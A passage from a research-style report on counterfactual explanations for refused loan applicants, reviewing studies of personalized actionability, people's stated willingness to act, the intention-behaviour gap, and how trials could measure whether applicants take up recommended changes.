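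One action can change several inputs, as the second job does here, and changing only a few inputs can require many actions. Explanations that alter few inputs are therefore not always easier to follow, though designers often prefer them because they look easier.

Both replies still depend on somebody knowing what each action requires of a person and what effect it has. Singh and Dourish's team took their candidate actions from financial-advice websites. Barocas and colleagues suggested a better source, records of what earlier applicants did between a refusal and an approval. They also called for research on what people do when they receive these explanations.

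### Costs that differ from person to person

Choosing a different scale would not resolve Barocas and colleagues' objection that distance doesn't measure how hard a change is for the applicant. The usual distance depends on how much people in a lender's data differ, so a year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither figure reflects the money, effort and time an applicant would need to make the changes, which vary from one person to the next.

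The obvious response is to ask her. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* works out what this would involve and what would follow. Before the system computes anything, each person marks the inputs she cannot change, which the paper calls hard constraints. She then ranks the others by difficulty or rates them on a scale, and these soft constraints become weights in her own cost function:

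cost = Σᵢ wᵢ × costᵢ

The sum runs over the inputs she says she can change, and wᵢ is larger for the ones she finds harder to change. In the loan example from the start of the report, the pay rise had a length of 1.4 and the fall in utilisation a length of 1.75. If she gives income a weight of 3 and utilisation a weight of 1, the lengths become 4.2 and 1.75, and the recommendation switches from a pay rise to lower utilisation on her cards.

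The paper tested the effect of hard constraints on partly simulated loan data with four changeable inputs: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. It compared two methods. One was an exact search that had full knowledge of the causal equations and accepted only plausible counterfactuals. The other, iCARMA, uses a pair of neural networks to select which inputs to change and by how much. It is far faster than the search, and it favours plausible results but does not require them. The researchers drew each person's changeable inputs at random.

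| Inputs each person can change | Exact search: finds a change that flips the output | iCARMA: finds a change that flips the output | iCARMA: result is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When applicants could change only two inputs, the exact search found no recommendation for nearly half of them. iCARMA still found one for almost everyone, but about half of its results described a less common kind of applicant than the one who had asked. On real credit records, iCARMA's success rate fell from 88% with all four inputs available to 75% with a random selection of them. Average cost barely rose in the simulated data, but that average covers only recommendations that would work, so it excludes applicants without a working recommendation.

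Soft constraints did less damage but protected people less. When everybody ranked the four inputs by difficulty but the system didn't use the rankings, the exact search recommended that 61% of people change the input they found hardest. When it used the rankings, with weights that rose evenly, the figure was still 44%. For iCARMA, using the rankings reduced the figure from 85% to 3%, but the plausible share of its results fell from 89% to 53%. A ranking also doesn't show whether someone is able to change her hardest input at all. If she can't, the system will count her as having recourse when she has none.

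The paper's last experiment, on fairness, gave every simulated applicant two inputs they could change. One profile leaned towards income and savings, and the other towards the amount and length of the loan. In one version, 90% of white applicants and 5% of the rest got the income-and-savings profile. Race affected nothing else in the data, yet the suggested changes differed between the groups in effort and plausibility. An audit that assumed everyone could change all four inputs would have missed these gaps.

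These results depend on invented preferences, as the paper acknowledges, so its 22% and 54% are not estimates of how many refused applicants have recourse. Estimating that would require asking real applicants how many of a lender's inputs they could change, and the answer may well be closer to one or two than to four. The experiment does establish that the share of applicants with recourse depends heavily on this number, and that any estimate of that share is too high if it uses a single action set for everybody.

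### Effects on the rest of a life

An applicant's income and employment record are inputs to a lender's credit decision, but changing them also affects the rest of her life. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who is thinking of changing jobs to get better health insurance. He is unlikely to stay in his job just because a lender advises him to increase his length of employment, and the advice would be bad for him if he followed it. A pay rise, on the other hand, may be a large change by the lender's measure and still be the best one to aim for, since it would help with everything else in the applicant's life.

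Such aims may lead an applicant to change inputs that the explanation left out, so she needs to know which inputs to leave unchanged as well as which to change.

Wachter and colleagues recognized part of this in 2017, when they suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career so that the counterfactual would describe a realistic situation. Their proposal to offer several counterfactuals also helps, because the applicant can choose among them using knowledge that the lender lacks. But to tailor the list properly, a lender would have to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a lender that wants to respect her choices has to pry into her life. Longer lists and interactive tools avoid the prying but reveal more of the model, and Barocas and colleagues doubted that firms worried about people copying or gaming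 their models would offer them. They suggested exploring a legal duty on lenders to act in the applicant's interest when choosing what to disclose.

The constraints in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* partly solve this problem. An applicant can mark her length of employment as something she won't cut short, and she doesn't have to tell the lender about her insurance. This reveals much less about her than a file on her circumstances would. It can keep harmful advice off the list, but it can't find the pay rise that would also help her in other ways unless she thinks to rate it as easy or worthwhile. She would also have to see the list of inputs first, and a lender that sends out four reason codes may not want to show her the rest.

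### Rating an explanation's actionability

If actionability depends on the person, one way to measure it is to ask people. Singh, Miller and their co-authors defined an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. They reviewed instruments from patient education, management research, shared medical decisions and computer security advice, drew 22 candidate questions from them, and cut these to seven. A respondent rates how far the information

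- is clear and easy to understand;
- helps her understand the reasons for the decision;
- is relevant to her personal circumstances;
- is socially appropriate;
- lets her find and correct misunderstandings about her situation;
- lets her identify at least one feasible action;
- lets her break an action into explicit steps.

The item on social appropriateness addresses the complaints about condescension in the earlier study, and the item on steps covers whether a person knows what to do. But "feasible" has to cover both whether she can influence the input and whether the change would be too burdensome for her. The instrument for security advice had separate questions about time, disruption and difficulty, while none of the seven items here is specifically about any of these.

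To test the questionnaire, the team recruited 165 people online and gave them invented cases about loans or employees who might resign. About half compared pairs of explanations and said which was more actionable, without being given a definition. The others rated explanations using the questionnaire's seven items. There were three kinds of explanation: a typical case from the data, a counterfactual, and a counterfactual with named actions. In the paired comparisons, people put counterfactuals with named actions first and typical cases last, as the researchers had expected.

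The ratings broadly agreed, but in the loan cases, explanations with named actions scored significantly higher than plain counterfactuals on only two items, the reasons for the decision and the explicit steps. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly on identifying a feasible action. One participant assumed that an average person would know how to improve a credit score. About 40 people rated the loan cases, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the pattern makes sense, because naming an action helps people see how to proceed more than it changes their view of whether they could. In the employee cases, explanations with named actions did significantly better only on the explicit steps.

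This validation compares one set of opinions with another. Singh and colleagues say that the ratings measure perceived actionability, and that it is still unknown how well they match what people can understand and carry out. The gap between the ratings and what people can do may be wider here than with real applicants, because the cases were invented. A participant who imagines being refused a loan can call a $3,500 repayment feasible without checking her bank balance, and the supervisors in the employee cases were judging explanations about someone else's working life. Testing whether the seven ratings predict behaviour would require collecting them from people whom a lender had actually refused, then finding out which of them made the change.

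## What people say they would do

Methods that recommend the nearest approved input assume that people will make a small change more readily than a large one. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) tested this assumption in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* with 362 working adults in Japan who were interested in a car loan, had no existing loans and earned less than ten million yen a year.

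Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. They supplied 16 facts about themselves, including their job grade, years of service, daily working hours and best score on an English test. Two weeks later, each received a refusal with five recommendations. The recommendations showed the participant's profile beside that of someone the imaginary lender would have approved, with the differences highlighted. Participants gave each recommendation two ratings from 1 to 7, one for whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and one for whether they would carry it out to get the loan.

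Tominaga and colleagues measured distance both by counting the items that differed and by summing the sizes of the differences, each divided by that item's range. They dropped recommendations that included a change the participant called impossible, leaving 1,738 of 1,810.

Neither distance was detectably related to whether people accepted the explanation. Willingness to act, however, was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the recommendations grew a little, and was roughly flat after that. Going by these answers, cutting a recommendation from twelve changes to eight would probably make people no more willing to act on it.

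The written comments help explain why acceptance of an explanation and willingness to act on it followed different patterns. One participant, who was advised to telework for two to four hours a day instead of under two, gave the explanation the lowest score and wrote "Almost same". Another, an ordinary employee compared with a company president, gave the top score because "the career is too different". People preferred small changes when considering whether to act. "If it was just working hours, I'd do it in a heartbeat," wrote someone who was advised to work a longer day. Another, facing 11 changes, wrote, "I don't want to change various things just to apply for a loan."

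One weakness of the acceptance result is that the suggested changes were not the reason for the refusals. The imaginary lender had a single rule, which participants didn't know: it refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income. The researchers left income off the profiles because otherwise every recommendation would have told people to earn more. They then based the recommendations on comparisons with people whose incomes were high enough, and whose other details just happened to differ from the participant's. Anyone who doubted that their teleworking hours were why they were refused was right. People might find a small change more believable if it were the actual reason. This problem affects the willingness ratings less, since that question presented the plan as a way to get the loan.

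### Personal weights and personal limits

Tominaga and colleagues concluded that measures of distance should adapt to the individual. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether this helps. In their pilot, 20 online workers each considered 20 imagined refusals and, for each, chose the more acceptable of two recommended changes. One option was always nearer by ordinary distance, and the other was nearer when the researchers weighted each input by how hard they thought it was to change.

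Participants chose the option with the shorter ordinary distance about 64% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues consider this a poor result for ordinary distance, but their own weights did worse than chance. In their comments, participants disagreed about which changes were hard. One would rather move from a private-sector job to a government job than borrow less. Two others ranked all five inputs and agreed that the loan amount was the easiest to change, but one ranked credit score second and the other ranked it last.

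For the main study, the researchers interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. They recruited them through student mailing lists at an American university, personal contacts and social media. In the first interview, participants considered 25 pairs of recommendations and said which they would be more willing to act on. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. The model gives every input i a strength βᵢ, and the probability that the person would rather change i than j is

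exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

If the invented lender's applicant had a strength of −1 for card utilisation and −2 for income, she would prefer changing her utilisation to changing her income about 73% of the time. Reversing the signs gives weights of 1 and 2 for her personal cost function.

In the second interview, participants chose between an option that was nearer by ordinary distance and one that was nearer by their own weights. They picked the personally weighted option 80.2% of the time on average. Only two of the 41 participants preferred the option nearer by ordinary distance in most of their pairs. Participants chose rounded targets about as often as exact ones, although the researchers had expected them to like round numbers.

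The interviewers also looked for the point at which a change became too much. If a participant preferred raising monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500, for example, the interviewer increased the target to $6,000, then $6,500, and so on until the participant switched to the alternative or rejected both. One participant could not realistically get a rise of more than 20% without changing jobs. Another ruled out credit scores above 780 because reaching them would take years of on-time payments. Someone with the first participant's limit would reject the 70% pay rise in the loan example, however little weight she gave to income.

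Choudhury and colleagues combined weights and limits into a model of how people choose. It discards any recommendation that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining one with the lowest weighted distance. The model correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%), though the researchers acknowledge that they built and tested it on the same data. Those 32 choices came from the only scenarios, out of 369 in this part of the study, in which participants found both options acceptable.

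However, people may choose one recommendation over another without being willing to carry it out. Some pilot participants picked a recommendation only because they thought the alternative was out of the question. The 80.2% figure therefore shows that personal weights are good at ranking recommendations, but it doesn't measure how many people would act on them.

### When the easier change is the less welcome one

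Langer and Valera, in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine they wanted to buy a house and that AI systems at five banks had refused them a loan. Each participant read all five rejection letters in random order. One gave no reason, one cited an insufficient bank balance, and one cited insufficient income. The other two said that a 10% higher income, or a 10% smaller loan, would improve the applicant's chances. After each letter, participants rated from 1 to 5 how actionable the explanation was, how attractive the bank was as a place to apply, and how fair the decision was.

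| Rejection letter | Actionability | Attractiveness of the bank | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.71 | 2.04 | 2.08 |
| Low balance or income (average of two letters) | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.97 |
| Earn 10% more | 3.55 | 3.20 | 3.21 |
| Borrow 10% less | 3.94 | 3.00 | 3.37 |

Participants responded much better to any reason than to none, and better to a recommended change than to a reason alone. They found advice to request a smaller loan more actionable than advice to raise their income, but they found the bank that gave it less attractive. The difference in perceived fairness between the two letters was not statistically significant. Langer and Valera attribute the lower attractiveness to people needing the sum they ask for. An applicant can reduce the amount on her form in a few seconds, but she then has to do without part of what she wanted.

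The letters that recommended a change also included more information about how the system worked, so better understanding could explain some of those letters' advantage. In answering the actionability questions, participants said whether they would know what to do differently and whether applying successfully would be easy, but not whether they would try to earn more or borrow less.

Preferences about the form of an explanation are even less direct evidence of behaviour. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021), respondents to two online surveys, of 216 and 960 people, chose between explanations for decisions about fictional consumers. They liked counterfactuals less than ranked lists of important features when a loan was approved, but neither format had a significant advantage when it was refused.

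Respondents in both surveys also generally preferred explanations with six features to explanations with three, despite the finding that people are most willing to act on the smallest changes. Extra features can make a refusal easier to understand even though changing them all is harder. A lender that chose the most popular explanations could therefore end up with ones that fewer people would act on.

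### Tools that ask people for their preferences

A tool can also let people shape the recommendation. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* cites studies in which users preferred personalised plans to generic ones and were more satisfied when they could express their preferences.

GAM Coach is a web tool that shows a refused applicant five plans and lets her rate how easy each input is to change, from "very easy" to "impossible", set a range she would accept for it, and cap the number of changes. It then produces five more plans. A rating of "very easy" divides the penalty for changing that input by ten, "very hard" multiplies it by ten, and "impossible" removes the input from the search. Users can also try out hypothetical values and see how the score changes.

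In a trial with 41 online workers who pretended to be refused applicants, 33 chose plans that reflected their own settings and 8 chose one of the original plans. They typically went through three rounds, and the plans they chose changed about two inputs on average, most often the loan amount. In the settings for their chosen plans, six people rated the loan amount very easy to change, while nine rated it impossible to change. Some participants liked plans that would help them in other ways, such as by lowering their card utilisation. Participants were told to keep exploring until they found a satisfactory plan, so we can't infer from the trial how many applicants would fail to find one. The trial also had no comparison group.

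In *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) worried that so much freedom could be confusing. In their alternative, users see one plan at a time and rate how achievable each change is, and the system uses the ratings to estimate how difficult different changes are for that user. Twelve university students tried this guided version and an exploratory one modelled on GAM Coach, playing a different fictional applicant each time. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with so few people. Some found the exploratory version more exciting, while one said that it took too long and confused her. Another thought that the guided version might interest someone who wanted a loan "in real life".

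*Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot that turns counterfactuals into health advice. A model predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease, and a program searches for changes that would lower the predicted risk, using only factors the patient can alter. An older language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then checks whether the suggestions are feasible, justifies them and breaks them into steps. If the user says a suggestion is impractical, the chatbot offers an alternative.

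The researchers recruited the 34 participants mainly from online heart disease groups and a Pilates studio, and asked them to play patients whose records came from the model's test data. With the chatbot's help, 28 could identify why a patient's risk was high, 32 could find ways to reduce it, and 30 could work out the effect of a particular change. Each task took two or three minutes. People who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher and were more likely to check the advice against the system's charts (65%, versus 29% of novices). No group received the counterfactuals without the chatbot, so it isn't clear how much the conversation helped.

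One novice told the chatbot, "I will try to follow these instructions to manage my health better," although the instructions were for somebody else's medical record. The researchers measured whether people could find and understand advice, which people must do before they can follow it, but did not measure any health behaviour.

### From intention to behaviour

None of these researchers reports checking later whether participants had changed anything, and in most cases there was nothing to check because the refusals were imaginary. Tominaga's participants were the most like real applicants because they wanted a car loan and used their own details, but following a plan would not have got them a loan.

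An imaginary refusal could also make people less willing to act, since there is no loan to gain. Langer and Valera suspect that actionable explanations matter more to people who have really been turned down. However, not having to make the changes pushes the answers upwards. The person who would lengthen their working day "in a heartbeat" did not have to work the extra hours. The surveys also left out the time a change takes. If the invented lender's applicant can put aside $250 a month, she will need to stick to her decision for 14 months to repay $3,500.

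*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments to measure how far intentions carry over into action. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. The difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations (d), was 0.66 for intentions but only 0.36 for behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person ranked above about 75% of the comparison group on intentions and about 64% on behaviour.

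*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) presents this result alongside two later meta-analyses, one by Rhodes and Dickau and one by McDermott and colleagues.

| Meta-analysis | Behaviour | Experiments | Change in intention (d) | Change in behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, 2006 | Various | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, 2012 | Physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
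| McDermott and colleagues, 2016 | Physical activity or healthy eating | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Behaviour changed a third to two thirds as much as intention did. Even this may overstate the effect of intention, because some treatments also change behaviour in other ways, such as by building confidence. Webb and Sheeran found 15 more experiments that barely changed intentions (0.07) but changed behaviour by 0.20.

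Surveys that measure people's intentions and later ask what they did are more encouraging. Across 465 such studies, Conner and Norman report an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and behaviour, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the correlation falls to 0.22 in the 239 studies that took past behaviour into account. Intentions predict behaviour partly because people often intend to carry on as before. An applicant who says she would pay down her cards may already be doing so. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* adds that even a strong correlation doesn't show how much behaviour would change if something changed people's intentions.

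The gap could well be wider for refused borrowers, because paying off a card often means spending less for months on a tight budget. According to Conner and Norman, intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult or conflicts with other goals, and the link between intentions and health behaviour is weaker among people in deprived circumstances. In one study, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 for people whose intentions held steady and 0.27 for those whose intentions shifted. Experiments that changed people's attitudes had less effect when the aim was to reduce a behaviour than when it was to increase one.

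Halving a willingness rating from one of the loan studies would still be wrong. The experiments in the meta-analyses compared people whose intentions a treatment had strengthened with people who did not get it. None of the loan studies estimated how much an explanation strengthens the intention to act. Langer and Valera included a letter with no explanation but didn't ask what people would do after reading it. Conner and Norman also define an intention as a decision or self-instruction to act, which is a stronger commitment than a rating given in an imagined situation.

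Planning and self-monitoring may help people carry out their intentions. A counterfactual explanation makes monitoring easier than a reason code does, because an applicant who is given a target of 25% card utilisation can compare her own utilisation with it every month.

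## How to define and measure uptake

A numerical target also gives researchers something to measure. Suppose the invented lender advises its applicant to reduce her card utilisation from 60% to 25%, and a year later it is 25%. This counts as uptake even if she only skimmed the letter and would have paid down her cards without it. To find out how much uptake the explanation caused, researchers need to compare people who received one with people who didn't.

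Researchers first have to set a deadline and decide whether the change must last. If the applicant repays $250 a month, she will still owe $3,000, or 30% of her limit, after a year. A one-year study would count her as missing the 25% target, which she would reach two months later. A study that counted everyone whose utilisation ever fell to 25% would be too lenient, because it would include someone who paid off her cards with a tax refund in April and ran them up again by June.

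### Where people drop out

An applicant can drop out at any of seven stages between a refusal and an approval:

- receiving the explanation, which includes opening it;
- understanding it well enough to say what she would have to change and by how much;
- intending to make the change;
- starting, which means moving the input towards the target;
- completing the change by the deadline;
- reapplying;
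- being approved.

Uptake covers both starting and completing a suggested change. The earlier stages matter because the same low completion rate can need different remedies, depending on where people drop out. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) sent randomly chosen borrowers quarterly emails about their credit scores, and only 48% opened any of them in the first year. A lender with similar figures might gain more by improving its emails than its recommendations.

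People also go through the stages out of order. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) gives three reasons why someone might reapply with the change only partly made. She may be able to pay down only two of the four cards the lender named, she may hope that a raise of $800 a month will be enough when the lender asked for $1,000, or she may mistake a list of required changes for a list of options. A smaller raise can be enough, since some methods recommend more than the minimum needed for approval. A study that follows only people who complete the change would miss those who reapply early, so researchers should record every stage for everyone the lender sent an explanation to.

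*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) builds these losses into a simulation. Simulated applicants are more likely to give up after repeated refusals or when the required changes are large. Those who try may fail, and applicants are more likely to reapply if they have made more of the changes or waited longer. The paper measures recourse feasibility, the share of recently refused applicants who come back with the change fully made, and recourse reliability, the share of those returning applicants whom the institution accepts. If 20 of 100 refused applicants return with the change made and 15 get the loan, feasibility is 20% and reliability is 75%.

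Feasibility counts only people who both complete the suggested changes and reapply, so an applicant who pays off her credit cards but never reapplies counts the same as one who ignored the suggestions. This makes it a poor measure of uptake, although it suits a designer who cares only about approvals.

### Partial changes and other routes

For a single numerical input, the natural measure is the fraction completed:

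fraction completed = (new value − old value) ÷ (target − old value)

If the applicant lowers her utilisation from 60% to 46%, she has completed (46 − 60) ÷ (25 − 60) = 0.4 of the change. The fraction is negative if her utilisation rises and above 1 if she overshoots. Capping it at 1 before averaging is sensible, so that one person's overshoot doesn't make up for another's inaction. The fraction is also erratic when the required change is small. Someone who needs to go from 27% to 25% but rises to 33% scores −3. Researchers should also report the change in percentage points.

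Completing 0.4 of the change doesn't bring 0.4 of the benefit. At 46% the lender still refuses her, although she saves the interest on $1,400 of debt.

Several inputs need a way to combine progress on each. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, used a projection, which measures how far a person has travelled in the recommended direction:

fraction completed = (new − old) · (target − old) ÷ |target − old|²

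Here "old", "new" and "target" are lists of values. The dot means multiplying the two sets of changes input by input and adding up the results. The denominator is the sum of the squared recommended changes. With one input, this is the same as the earlier formula.

In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI-generated recommendation, and could then revise their choices. Of these, 81% revised their choices, completing 0.51 of the recommended change on average. Counting everyone else as zero lowers the average to 0.41. Choi and colleagues also measured direction separately, on a scale where 1 means moving directly toward the recommendation and 0 means moving at right angles to it. The average was 0.65, because people also made changes that weren't recommended. These extra changes explain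 why the average distance from the recommendation fell by only 21%. Measuring uptake by the remaining distance would therefore have understated how much people responded to the recommendation.

Unlike pension shares, a loan applicant's inputs have different units. Suppose the lender recommends $14,000 more income and 17.5 points less utilisation, and she makes the full change in utilisation but none in income. If researchers divide each input by the first pair of deviations from the start of the report ($20,000 and 20 points), she has completed 61% of the recommendation. With the second pair ($15,000 and 25 points), she has completed 36%. By the lender's formula, she has gained 0.7 of the 1.4 she was short, or 50%. There is no single true figure, so it is safer to report progress on each input separately, along with the share of people who made every recommended change.

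She might also win approval by a route the lender never mentioned. If the letter recommended lower utilisation and she got a $28,000 pay rise instead, her uptake is zero even though she has the loan. If researchers record uptake and approval separately, they don't have to classify her as a success or a failure of the advice. They can also check whether an explanation diverts people from other routes. For example, someone who spends her evenings on a second job to pay off her cards may have less time to look for a better main job.

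Zhou showed that if someone asks for a new recommendation partway through, some search methods recommend a different input, which can waste the changes already made and even send the person in circles. A method that always finds the lowest-cost approved input, by Zhou's measure of cost, keeps recommending the same one as the person approaches it. With other methods, researchers should measure the fraction completed against the first recommendation and also record any later ones.

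### Why raw rates mislead

If 30% of refused applicants make the recommended change within a year, some of them would have made it anyway. This is easy to overlook when the rate is high. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommended how to distribute medicines among health facilities in Sierra Leone. Planners could override it, but the overlap between their allocations and the recommended ones was between 0.89 and 1, which is close to complete uptake. This doesn't show how much the system changed their decisions, because planners using the old method would also have sent many of the same medicines to the same places.

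Refused applicants also tend to recover, since many of them apply at a low point. Suppose our applicant's utilisation is normally about 45%, but a car repair raised it to 60%. When it returns to normal, she will have "completed" 0.43 of the change without trying to follow any advice. Roll and Moulton (2016), in *The Impact of Credit Counseling on Consumer Outcomes*, found a similar pattern among Americans who sought credit counselling. Clients arrived with falling credit scores and more missed payments, often after losing a job or facing an unexpected expense, and were back to their earlier levels about a year later. In a study that began at the first appointment and had no comparison group, the whole recovery would have looked like an effect of counselling.

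The lender's own records can overstate uptake because they usually show what an applicant changed only if she reapplies. Imagine that 25 of 100 refused applicants make the change and 20 of them reapply, while 15 of the other 75 also reapply. The lender sees 35 returning applicants, 20 of whom have made the change, and could conclude that uptake is 57% when it is 25%. The records also omit people who borrowed elsewhere, including some who got their loan by following the advice.

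Asking people what they did also covers those who never came back, but many will overstate what they did. They may misremember, or say what they think the researcher wants to hear. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies reported following the chatbot's advice.

### A hypothetical trial

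A randomised trial deals with the first two problems, because changes that would have happened anyway, including recoveries, should be equally common in both groups. Excess uptake is the rate of the recommended change among people given the explanation, minus its rate among comparable people who weren't. To calculate it, researchers have to work out a recommendation for everyone, so they know which change to count for each person, and withhold it from the control group.

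In a hypothetical trial, 3,000 rejected applicants could each have got the loan by cutting their credit utilisation by 35 percentage points. Half of them, chosen at random, receive this explanation. An American lender would still have to give the control group the principal reasons for refusal, at least on request, so the trial would measure the effect of adding a specific target to those reasons.

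| Within a year (hypothetical) | Explanation (1,500) | No explanation (1,500) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut utilisation by 35 points | 450 (30%) | 330 (22%) | 8 points |
| Later approved | 270 (18%) | 210 (14%) | 4 points |

Excess uptake is 30 − 22 = 8 percentage points, just over a quarter of the raw rate. The intention-to-treat effect on approval is 18 − 14 = 4 percentage points, the difference between everyone offered an explanation and everyone not offered one, whether or not they acted. Offering 1,500 explanations therefore produced 120 extra cuts in utilisation and 60 extra approvals.

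The number of people a trial needs depends mostly on the size of the difference it is looking for. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate number in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates with and without the explanation. For uptake, this gives 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0064, or about 470 per group. For approval, it gives 7.85 × (0.1476 + 0.1204) ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,300.

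A trial with 470 people in each group would therefore be large enough to measure the effect on uptake, but would have only about a 39% chance of detecting the effect on approvals. If the researchers found a third of the way through the year that half the recipients had never opened the letter, the expected effect on approvals would fall from 4 points to 2, and they would need about 5,000 people in each group to detect it.

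### The effect among people moved to act

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that randomly assigning an offer doesn't randomise who takes it up. Comparing the approval rates of people who cut their utilisation and people who didn't can therefore mislead. The people who paid off their cards may be the ones who got a pay rise, which would have improved their scores anyway.

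The usual solution is to treat the trial as an encouragement design, a term that *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses for experiments that assign encouragement at random and leave people free to ignore it. Burke et al. (2019) used such a design to study credit-builder loans, which are meant to help people establish a credit record, with more than 1,500 members of an American credit union. Under certain assumptions, dividing one difference by the other gives the average effect of the change among people who made it because of the encouragement:

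effect among those moved to act = effect on approval ÷ excess uptake = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5

On this calculation, half of the people who cut their utilisation because of the explanation got a loan they would otherwise have been denied. Random error alone makes this figure imprecise. With 1,500 people in each group, the 95% interval is roughly 5 to 11 percentage points for the increase in uptake and 1 to 7 for the increase in approval. The interval for the ratio is about 0.1 to 0.9 if uptake and approval are unrelated within each group, and somewhat narrower if they are positively correlated.

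Random assignment is the easiest assumption to satisfy. The explanation must also lead at least some people to make the change, and it must not deter anyone who would have made it anyway. For example, an applicant who was already paying off her cards might give up when she learns that she has to reach 25%. If the explanation led 10% of people to make the change and deterred 2%, excess uptake would still be 8 points, but the ratio would no longer describe the people who changed because of the explanation.

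One applicant's explanation must also not affect another's outcome. It could in Ceccon and colleagues' simulation, where the institution accepts a fixed number of people each round. If the lender in the trial had only 480 loans to give these applicants, the explanations would have moved 30 loans from the control group to the explanation group without adding any approvals.

The exclusion restriction, which requires the explanation to affect approval only by changing uptake, is harder to defend. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls it the most critical, and typically the most controversial, assumption behind the method. Around 1980, a well-known experiment at an Indiana clinic sent randomly chosen doctors letters encouraging them to give their patients flu shots. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) re-analysed data on 2,893 patients from the experiment and noted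 that earlier researchers had doubted the assumption, because a letter could affect patients' health directly. For patients who would have had the shot anyway, the letter might have prompted other precautions. The assumption seemed safer for patients who would not have had the shot even if their doctor got a letter.

A counterfactual explanation could break the restriction for both kinds of people. In the hypothetical trial, about 330 people in the explanation group would have cut their utilisation regardless. Learning from the explanation that they now qualify may prompt some of them to reapply. If 30 reapply and get a loan for that reason, they account for 2 of the 4 points, and the effect among those moved to act falls from 0.5 to 0.25. People who never cut their utilisation may benefit too. They might notice that the lender has the wrong balance on file and get it corrected, or ask for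 a smaller loan. Wachter and colleagues intend these explanations partly to help people contest decisions, so an explanation that works as intended is likely to violate the restriction.

A direct effect of encouragement on the outcome biases the ratio more when few people act because of the encouragement. In a simulation in *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023), encouragement changed the behavior of only 15% of people. The true effect for them was 0.50, but encouragement also had a direct effect of 0.20 on everyone else. The ratio attributes the direct effect on the 85% to the 15%, which makes it too high by 0.85 × 0.20 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.1. In the lender's trial, a direct effect of one percentage point on the 92% whose behavior the explanation did not change would add more than 0.11 to the ratio.

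If an explanation raises approvals only through uptake, its effect on approval can't be larger than excess uptake, because nobody can gain more than one approval. Comparing the two is therefore a partial check for other effects. A trial that found 8 points of excess uptake and 10 points of extra approvals would prove that the explanation also raised approvals in some other way. If the trial found only 4 points of extra approvals, uptake might or might not be the only cause.

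Counting uptake as all or nothing also leaves out partial changes. An applicant who cuts her utilisation by 25 points and earns $8,000 more reaches the lender's threshold exactly. If the explanation prompted the cut, it helped her get the loan, but the trial records no uptake. Marshall (2016), in *Coarsening Bias*, showed that this kind of coding usually inflates the ratio, because the numerator includes the benefits of partial changes but the denominator excludes the changes. In his example, on education and voting in Britain, replacing years of schooling with a yes-or-no measure of finishing high school tripled the estimate. If partial cuts produced 1 of the 4 points in the lender's trial, the effect of a full cut would be 3 ÷ 8, or about 0.38.

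Marshall addresses this by measuring the amount of change, such as the fraction completed, and estimating an average effect per unit. That works well for schooling, where each extra year may matter. It is awkward for a credit threshold, where a 35-point cut may achieve nothing until the last point. Marshall suggests that the intention-to-treat effect may be preferable when the response is this uneven.

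"Cut utilisation by at least 35 points" can also cover several treatments. Gabriel, Sachs and Sjölander (2024), in *The impact of coarsening an exposure on partial identifiability*, call a grouped treatment well defined only if every version would have the same effect on the outcome. Repaying $3,500 and getting a higher card limit produce the same score, so grouping them is well defined if the outcome is the lender's decision, but not if it is the applicant's financial health. When some versions are poorly defined, Gabriel and colleagues recommend putting them in a separate category and calculating upper and lower bounds on the effect of the others.

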